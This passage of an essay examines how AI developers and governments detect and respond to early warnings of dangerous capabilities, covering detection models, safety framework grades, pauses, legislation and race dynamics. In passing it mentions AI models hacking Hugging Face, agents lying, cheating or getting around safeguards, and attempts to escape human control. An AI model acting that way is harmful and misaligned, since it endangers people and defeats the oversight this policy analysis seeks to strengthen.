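The trial with 153 novices is the closest thing so far to a limit eval in biology. By the time its results came out, the companies needed an answer about newer models, which illustrates the main weakness of the approach.

In *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, aims to give earlier warning of a hazard by identifying its precursory capabilities, the skills that the harmful act requires. It proposes that each step from basic skills toward unacceptable risk could trigger its own safeguards.

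Suppose an attack needs four skills, and a model is 95% reliable at three of them but 20% reliable at the fourth. If the skills are independent, the model completes the attack about 17% of the time. A tester who sees only that figure can't tell whether the model is mediocre at all four skills or weak at just one. With a separate score for each skill, the tester can see that improving the fourth to 95% would raise the success rate to about 81%, and can set a warning threshold for that skill.

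Apollo Research also proposes that developers who find a precursory capability report it to a government AI safety institute before releasing the model. The institute would classify the information by how close the capability was to a dangerous one, and could alert its counterparts abroad. Early warning would help governments most, since they take the longest to respond. The scheme would also require companies to agree on the list of precursory capabilities, and Apollo Research suggests that the Frontier Model Forum start by seeking consensus among developers.

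### Why detection falls behind

Even with a well-placed alarm level, tests can miss an ability that a model has. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how this happens. They make four assumptions:

1. Danger lies on a single scale, y, and evaluators can rank their tests along it.
2. Each part of the scale has a test sensitivity, r(y), which is high where the tests are good at detecting that level of danger.
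3. Evaluators take the highest level that any test detects, ŷ, as their estimate.
4. A test for more danger than the AI system really poses never detects anything, so there are no false alarms.

If the true level is y_t, the chance that the estimate is no higher than some level y is

P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y_t.

This is the chance that every test between y and the true level misses. The estimate can be too low but never too high, and the bias is its average shortfall.

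Let one unit on the scale be one doubling of ability, and suppose, as an invented figure, that sensitivity is 2 everywhere. The estimate is then half a doubling too low on average. The chance of noticing that a system has crossed a threshold is 1 − e^(−2d), where d is how far past it the system has gone:

| Distance past the threshold | Time since crossing, if ability doubles every 4 months | Chance of detection |
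|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 doublings | 2 months | 63% |
| 1 doubling | 4 months | 86% |
| 1.5 doublings | 6 months | 95% |

The top row shows most clearly why a safety margin is needed. When a system reaches the dangerous level, an alarm set at that level has no chance of having gone off yet, while one set 1.5 doublings lower (the 2.8-fold margin from the earlier example) has a 95% chance. If the tests are half as sensitive, that chance falls to 78%, so a margin that covers only the time between tests is too narrow unless the tests are nearly perfect.

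Gaps between tests are a bigger problem. Suppose the tests reach only level 5 and a system rises to level 8. The average estimate stays at 4.5, and the evaluators never notice the system crossing a threshold at 6, however often they test. Anthropic was close to this position with Claude Opus 4.6, when its models had reached the top of most of its autonomous research tests.

Bova and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to divide their effort between tests just above the current estimate of ability and tests for much more severe dangers. The nearer tests keep the estimate accurate, and the harder ones limit how long a crossed threshold can go unnoticed if ability jumps. The AI Security Institute needed five months to build its hardest simulated network, so a team that starts building the harder test only after a model has passed the easier one may well be too late.

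They also expect failures caused by uncertainty about the pace of progress and by competition between companies. Either one can stop anyone from developing good tests, or stop decision-makers from acting on the results.

The model helps people reason about tests but doesn't measure real ones. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution of the estimates will usually be hard to quantify. Danger from biology and danger from hacking don't obviously fit on one scale. The assumption that there are no false alarms is a bigger limitation, because it means that a lower alarm level is always better at catching danger and never has a downside. The model can show why a company needs a margin, but someone choosing the size of that margin also has to weigh the burden of acting too early.

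### Grades for the written policies

In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI published grades for the 12 companies' frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored each one on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

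| Area | Median | Best practice from all companies combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Thresholds are in the last row, where even the combined best practice is poor. The researchers wanted companies to state the greatest risk they would accept, as a probability and a severity, and then translate it into pairs of measurable thresholds, one for the danger and one for the safeguard. To use invented figures, a company might promise that if a model raises novices' success at a stand-in task from 5% to 25%, its filters will stop 99% of harmful requests. The thresholds should include safety margins, since dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without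 saying how to measure them.

Most companies also scored near zero on looking for dangers not already on their lists, and a margin below a known threshold doesn't help with those dangers. Some revisions had weakened earlier commitments without clear justification.

Stelling and colleagues caution that they graded what companies wrote, which may differ from what companies do. Anthropic's sixfold buffer, for example, was stated precisely, but the company could not reliably establish it. Low scores still matter because outsiders can't predict from these texts what a company will do or check afterwards whether it kept its word. California's SB 53 may make this worse. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, which gives companies a reason to avoid measurable promises.

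### When no test can rule the danger out

A threshold set with a safety margin is useful only while some test can show that a model is below it. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that the easy tests then in use would stop providing reassurance as models improved. Fourteen months later, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that ruling out that threshold with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like." One of those assessments was the survey of 16 employees that METR criticized. By then, Anthropic had promised to publish a report on sabotage risks for each clearly more capable model, so that it would not depend on such judgments alone.

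Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes flexibility as the new version's fundamental design principle and accuses the company of breaking promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The policy gives two main reasons. The first is that if one company paused while the others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. The second is that the science of testing is too immature for anyone to specify in advance which results would show that a model had passed a threshold. Google similarly says that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis."

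The argument about competitors is a serious defense of dropping the promise to pause, but it doesn't justify dropping the margin, because a company can publish how close its models are to a threshold without promising to stop there. The argument about immature science is relevant to the margin, and Anthropic's own experience with the sixfold buffer supports that argument. But it also means nobody can currently say how much warning the policy gives.

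Anthropic now relies on written arguments that outsiders can examine. In its section on misaligned AI, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes numbered claims, such as "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities," and lists their limitations. One is that the relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale," which a safety margin is supposed to guard against. Anthropic must get an outside review if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and has significant redactions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's oversight bodies, asks for one. A review requested by the Trust may be private. Reviews can be effective, since METR's showed how close the private report's figures came to the threshold for automated AI research.

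That threshold gives a different kind of early warning, because Anthropic can meet it either by observing the pace of progress double or by expecting it to. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10, 2026, that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models." A day earlier, Anthropic had judged with some uncertainty that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

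Acting on a forecast gives Anthropic more time to respond than waiting for test scores would. In an earlier version of the same filing, the company admitted that it had in the past identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a test result. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't identify the future models or give the expected speedup or its date, and that Anthropic had METR leave forecasts for future models out of its public assessment. The warning also had little immediate effect that outsiders could see. The policy lists planned measures, such as logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for threats, and Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

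Companies could also protect a margin by slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, along with testing, audits and evaluators based inside the companies. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers halting AI development neither feasible nor desirable. If a speed limit lengthened the doubling time from four months to eight, a company that tested every six months would need a margin of 1.7-fold instead of 2.8-fold to cover the time between tests. Slower development would also leave more time to build harder tests before the old ones became too easy, which a wider margin would not do.

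## Deciding when to act on an uncertain warning

Every response to a warning, including slowing development, has downsides. If the warning is false, people bear them for nothing. How probable a danger must be to justify acting depends on how serious the action's downsides are and how much harm it can still prevent.

Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss if the danger arrives and nobody has prepared, e the share of L that action can still prevent, and p the probability of the danger. Without action, the expected loss is pL. With action, it is C + p(1 − e)L. Acting is better on average when

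p > C/(eL)

Karnofsky makes the same comparison in words, saying that safeguards should reduce expected damage by enough to outweigh their downsides, which include delaying or restricting useful AI.

### What waiting gains and loses

Suppose that C is 50 and L is 1,000, in billions of dollars. The last column of this table is for a cheaper step that costs 2 and prevents a fifth as much:

| Time left | Share of the loss that full action can prevent | Probability that justifies full action | Probability that justifies the cheap step |
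|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 0.9 | 6% | 1% |
| Three months | 0.2 | 25% | 5% |
| Almost none | 0.05 | 100% | 20% |

Waiting usually improves the evidence, but later action prevents less of the loss, so it takes stronger evidence to justify. Even perfect evidence can come too late to be worth waiting for. If the danger has a 10% chance of arriving in two years, and acting now costs 50 and would prevent a loss of 900, the expected gain from acting now is 0.1 × 900 − 50, or 40. Waiting for a perfect test three months before the danger leaves time to prevent a loss of only 200, so the expected gain is 0.1 × (200 − 50), or 15. Waiting is better only if the probability of danger is below about 7%. But if the perfect test came after six months, when action could still prevent 70% of the loss, waiting would be better at any probability below 20%.

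The rule can also favor an unreliable early indicator over a reliable late one. In the invented example of 100 model generations, the early indicator gave 4 correct alarms and 19 false ones, and the late indicator gave about 4.8 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones. If the early alarms come two years ahead and the late ones three months ahead, responding to every early alarm gains 4 × 900 − 23 × 50, or 2,450, while responding to every late alarm gains about 620. These gains depend heavily on the cost of responding: if each response cost 150 instead of 50, the early indicator would barely be worth using and the late one would lose money.

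Reversible measures justify acting on weaker signals, because people can stop paying for them once the danger no longer looks real. Suppose a measure costs 50 in total, but a conclusive test becomes available after people spend the first 10. The measure then costs 50 if the danger is real and 10 if it isn't. Two years ahead, the probability of danger needed to justify acting falls from 6% to about 1%.

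Some useful steps take little effort from the start. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a clearinghouse that collects evidence from AI developers and others about capabilities with both harmful and defensive uses. It would pass important reports to the people who can prepare defenses. Reporting above a compute threshold takes similarly little effort.

The rule depends on accurate inputs, and e is especially hard to estimate. e can also be low very early on, when nobody yet knows what to prepare. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing AI in 2023 would have made little sense because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument about alignment research, but it applies less to preparations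 that don't require a capable model to study, such as stockpiling vaccines or securing computer networks.

### How long laws and pauses take

A measure can prevent nothing until it takes effect, so a long response time can reduce e to zero. In November 2026 three members of Congress outlined the SAFE AI Act, a bill to regulate the most advanced AI models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judge it the strongest of three serious bills. The bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

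Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of it would take effect 18 months later, in July 2028. Kinniment and colleagues estimated that time horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow 32-fold in 18 months, and a 27-hour horizon would become 864 hours, more than five months of full-time work. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. If he was right, most of the law would take effect at least ten months too late.

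Legislators have to act on forecasts because tests of today's models cannot settle how likely the danger will be once the law is in force.

The draft bill does include an emergency power to halt a model, available almost immediately. But in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor, describes this power as one for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger." The bill would thus leave an 18-month gap in which the government could respond to an immediate danger but could do little about one a year away.

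A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress had a similar weakness, because it would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

Governments can act in less than 18 months. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require companies to slow down, and that setting up the rules would take little time. In early December, the White House's SI Force gave leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. But hiring an auditor is much easier than building a new regulator, and a deadline doesn't guarantee a good audit.

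Companies can act faster still, but a quick response may gain very little time. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer. The estimated delay is short mainly because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research.

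Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect on the arrival of superintelligence. Lifland's estimates cover two other milestones:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
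|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (Gould and Bostock) | | | 126 days |
| 60–90 days (Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | |

A waiting period gains more time than a single delay because it applies to each new model, but researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

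According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since six weeks is a large sacrifice for a company in a close race even if it gives the rest of the world only a few days. Lifland's figure also leaves out what Anthropic did with the time, which it wanted mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Those uses could make the delay worthwhile even if it postponed nothing.

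Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after earlier slowdowns that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. Having the tools ready would shorten the response time without committing anyone to a slowdown. Because this step demands little, weak evidence of danger is enough to justify it, although a government would still have to decide when to use the tools.

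### Acting before a clear warning

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues against waiting for a clear warning because one may never come. Two of its researchers make this argument in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. They also argue that a rogue superintelligence would not make a clumsy attack that people could survive and learn from, so a disaster that serves as a warning would almost certainly involve a weaker AI.

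People might then draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to start a pandemic, companies could argue that the world urgently needed better AI for pandemic defense. Investigators might also struggle to show that AI was involved. MIRI gives COVID-19 as an example of an unheeded warning. It takes no position on where the virus came from, but argues that even a remote chance of a laboratory leak should have led governments to ban the riskiest virus research, which they did not do.

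In terms of the rule, MIRI expects e to reach zero before p becomes clear, and L to include everyone's life. MIRI considers disaster the likely result of building superintelligence with current methods, so its argument doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

The events of 2026 are the best evidence against MIRI's pessimism about warnings. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, and although nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly said the breach had forced the company to pause training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also quotes him as saying AI development may have to slow so that society can prepare. Amodei cites the incident as one of his two reasons for supporting a slowdown.

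MIRI could reply that it allowed for a response but warned that it might be minimal or misguided. So far, companies have announced short, voluntary delays, and Congress has not passed a law. MIRI also accepts that a minor disaster could lead to a ban if people in government had already prepared. That makes preparation valuable even if a clear warning does come.

Amodei opposes stopping AI development entirely, partly because doing so could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay medical and other benefits. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. This plan addresses part of Amodei's concern, but it requires someone to judge correctly how large the American lead is.

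In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour won't save a driver who can't see the edge. The comparison holds only if there is an edge nearby and stopping is safe. Amodei's argument about authoritarian states implies that stopping isn't safe, and people who expect AI to develop like earlier technologies doubt that there is an edge nearby.

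### Committing in advance and requiring evidence

Karnofsky's tripwires are part of what he calls "if-then commitments", in which a company decides how it will respond before there is evidence of a dangerous capability. This avoids most of the expense of a false alarm because the company needs the expensive safeguards only when tests show the capability. People who disagree about when a danger will arise can also agree on what to do if it does.

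Karnofsky acknowledges that his proposed triggers lack detailed supporting research. But he argues that this research could take years, and by then it might be difficult or impossible to prevent harm. AI companies aren't waiting for a full cost-benefit analysis before building larger models, so he sees no reason for them to wait for one before committing to safeguards.

A company can reinterpret or abandon a promise once keeping it becomes burdensome. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, and Cotra thought the company had crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated progress before it said so. But such a commitment did make Anthropic activate stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 before it had proof of danger. Written promises can't stop a company from retreating, but they also help outsiders notice when it does.

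A law could make the promises binding, but officials would still have to interpret the evidence. Lifland expects disputed judgments to be unavoidable whenever a government blocks models because of their risk. He still thinks governments should have that power, but he prefers to slow progress by capping the computing power companies use for AI research. A cap doesn't require proof that a particular model is dangerous, though someone still has to choose its level.

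In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell accept that policy should rest on evidence but argue that regulators should first make sure someone produces it. They recommend measures such as independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They also warn that demands for more evidence can delay regulation, as they did in debates over tobacco and fossil fuels.

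Companies hold much of the evidence about AI risk but have little commercial reason to look for bad news or publish it. The decision rule favors collecting evidence because doing so costs little and can improve p while e is still high. The evidence can also show that a restriction is unnecessary, so people who doubt the danger have a reason to support collecting it too.

The main objection is that governments may study a problem instead of dealing with it. If a safeguard takes 18 months to build, a government that spends a year collecting evidence first may finish too late. But Casper and colleagues propose collecting evidence as a first objective for regulation, and a government can start building safeguards while it does so. The rules also have to require the right information, which California's law failed to do in the case of the Hugging Face hack.

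### Resilience instead of restrictions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put more weight on the harm that unnecessary action can cause. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new technology slowly. They favor resilience, meaning defenses that limit the damage from an attack or accident and speed up recovery. They oppose drastic restrictions based on speculative forecasts, partly because these could concentrate control of AI in a few companies.

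They had argued a year earlier that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. There are no comparable past events from which to calculate a rate, and no tested theory from which to derive one. If they are right, the decision rule can't justify a burdensome restriction, because nobody knows whether p is above the threshold. They prefer policies that are useful across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones.

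Resilience can bring benefits beyond protection from AI, which a simple comparison of C and L can miss. For example, fixing a flaw in a hospital's software also protects it from human attackers. If the work costs 50 but brings 40 in other benefits, its net cost is 10, and the probability that justifies acting two years ahead falls from 6% to about 1%. Resilience also protects against open-weight models, which remain available even after a company restricts its own models.

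Narayanan and Kapoor also expect safety rules, such as US regulation of medical devices, to keep AI's spread slow in high-risk work, a prediction quoted in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's critical response. Such rules may well slow a hospital's adoption of AI, but criminals don't need a regulator's approval to use a hacking tool. Britain's cyber agency reported a marked rise in AI-driven attacks within months of a model first completing a simulated attack.

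Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this is why defenders need support, and that ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all of those attacks. But building resilience takes time too, as the backlog of unfixed software flaws shows.

Karnofsky leaves fraud off his list of triggers because he expects that, if AI made fraud much easier, banks would improve their defenses after the early cases, before losses became too large. This suggests that learning from early cases works when each one does limited damage. It works badly for an engineered pandemic, where the first case could be catastrophic. Much of the disagreement about when to act is therefore about whether AI risks mostly resemble fraud or pandemics.

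### What standard of proof to require

In an essay about the dispute over proof, published in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra compares science to a court. Courts exclude some evidence that a perfectly rational person would use, such as rumors about where the defendant was, because looser rules would let bias in. Scientists likewise insist on methods, such as registering an experiment's design in advance, that make conclusions slower to reach but easier for people with different beliefs to accept.

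The delay can last decades. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change came out 94 years later.

Cotra strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how dangerous AI is, but she has more sympathy than most people worried about AI for their objection to basing policy on speculative probabilities. If governments relaxed their standards of evidence in general, she expects vaccine bans would be a more likely result than careful AI regulation. But she thinks slow standards of evidence have "a serious chance of getting us killed" with AI, because the technology changes faster than researchers can study it.

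She hopes agreement can also come faster. Each new model provides more evidence, and researchers have already seen thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating or getting around safeguards. She thinks the evidence could be enough to support serious technical standards, though she doesn't expect it to become as strong as the evidence that tobacco causes cancer.

Police need much less evidence to open an investigation than a court needs to convict. Governments could similarly require a report when the evidence is weak and stop a training run only when it is stronger. Cotra doesn't spell out this compromise, but the decision rule supports it, because more burdensome measures require stronger evidence.

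But it doesn't support requiring near-certainty for every costly measure. With a cost C of 50 and a loss L of 1,000, requiring 95% certainty would be right only if action could prevent just 5% of the loss. A government that applied that standard two years ahead would reject many measures whose expected benefit was several times their cost. However, the calculation assumes an honest estimate of the probability p, and strict standards exist partly because people with something to gain may give a dishonest one.

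### Why rivals discount each other's warnings

A company that persuades its competitor to slow down may benefit even if the danger isn't real. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, examines the consequences for two competing companies that each have a private early warning system. Each company decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

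One result is a "hysteresis trap", in which both companies wait for too high a level of risk before acting because they fear falling behind. Hysteresis means that a system's present state depends partly on its past. Applying the decision rule to invented numbers can illustrate the trap. Suppose a safety project costs 50 and would prevent 900 in damage from the company's own model, and a company acting alone also loses 100 to its competitor.

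| What a company expects its competitor to do | Cost of acting | Probability that justifies acting |
|---|---|---|
| Act too | 50 | 6% |
| Carry on | 150 | 17% |

If both companies put the danger at 10%, each should act if it expects the other to, and carry on if it doesn't. Two companies with a record of racing could therefore keep racing, even if two with a record of acting together would continue to do so when facing the same danger with the same evidence. Without an agreement, a warning would have to raise both racing companies' estimates above 17% to get them to act, or above 75% if action could prevent only 200 of the damage.

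The paper's other main result is that a company can undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing only what makes a warning look more severe. Suppose there are ten independent tests, each with an 80% chance of detecting a real danger and a 5% chance of a false alarm. A competitor who initially puts the probability of danger at 5% should raise that estimate to 46% after one alarming result from a test chosen at random. If the company ran all ten tests and published only the worst result, the competitor should raise the estimate to 12%, because when there is no danger, at least one of the ten tests will still give a false alarm 40% of the time. A competitor may also discount an honest company's warning if it can't tell how the company chose what to publish.

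The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when competitors are close to being able to verify the evidence themselves. But competitors can most easily check a new ability once their own models nearly have it, and by then much of the lead time has gone. For example, Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill became much harder to dismiss as one company's claim when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of tests.

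Independent evaluators with access inside several companies, the first step Amodei proposes in his plan, could make verification possible sooner. A common test, such as one for Pachocki's proposed shared limits on pretraining loss, would also leave each company less free to choose its evidence.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a winner-takes-all race and finds that even a warning everyone believes may not slow the race, and can speed it up if each competitor considers itself safer than the others. As a simplified example, suppose winning is worth 100, losing is worth nothing, and everyone would lose 1,000 in a disaster. A company thinks it would build the technology safely 90% of the time and its competitor 80%. By its own estimate, the expected loss from a disaster is 100 if it wins and 200 if its competitor wins, so the risk of disaster gives it another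 reason to try to win.

If the company goes first, its expected result is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000, or −10. If its competitor goes first, the company's expected result is −0.2 × 1,000, or −200, so going first is better by 190. If a warning doubles the estimated loss from a disaster to 2,000, going first becomes better by 290. If the company thought its competitor was equally safe, the expected loss from a disaster would be the same whoever went first, and only the prize would be a reason to hurry. The paper concludes that a warning helps only if it changes the incentives, for example by leading governments to make companies liable for the harm they cause.

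The calculation leaves out a joint slowdown, which could be better for both companies than either going first. That option requires each company to trust that the other has slowed down.

People outside the industry also discount companies' warnings. After Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think it was "a genuine call to slow down." His reason is that he thinks Amodei wants to keep going at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking regulation that would benefit the company.

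### False alarms and lost credibility

Repeated false alarms can also make people stop believing warnings, even when nobody doubts the motives of the people giving them. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

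It can be rational to ignore an alarm from a system with a poor record. Suppose an official thinks an AI warning system is equally likely to be good, with half of its alarms correct, or poor, with one in six correct. The official should give the first alarm a 33% chance of being right. If the first three alarms are false, the system is probably poor, and the fourth alarm's chance of being right falls to about 23%. If the danger is three months away and an alarm needs a 25% chance of being right to justify action, the official should act on the first alarm and ignore the fourth.

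A false alarm therefore also does harm by making later warnings less credible. Adding this harm to C raises the threshold for warning the public more than the threshold for preparing quietly. If a company secures its models against theft and later finds it didn't need to, it has wasted some money but hasn't given the public a reason to doubt its next warning.

MIRI worries about a related pattern, which it calls the "Lemoine effect" after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. Someone raises an alarm about an AI that is still too weak to justify it, and others dismiss the alarm. When a stronger model does something similar, people treat it as old news. MIRI expects this to happen with AI systems' attempts to escape human control, which may attract less attention as the systems become more capable.

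False alarms and competition call for different remedies. Even a company whose warnings had always been right would face suspicion from a competitor that stood to lose by believing it, so someone both companies trust needs to check its evidence. Verification does little when a company honestly reports a warning from an indicator that is often wrong. The people using that indicator have to measure how often it is wrong and set their response accordingly.

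Forecasters can make it easier to judge how far to trust their warnings by attaching a probability and a date to each one. If a forecaster issues many warnings at 20%, about four in five should not come true, and people can check this over time. Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 warnings about biological weapons had neither a probability nor a date, so people could learn little from them about how far to trust the companies' next warning.
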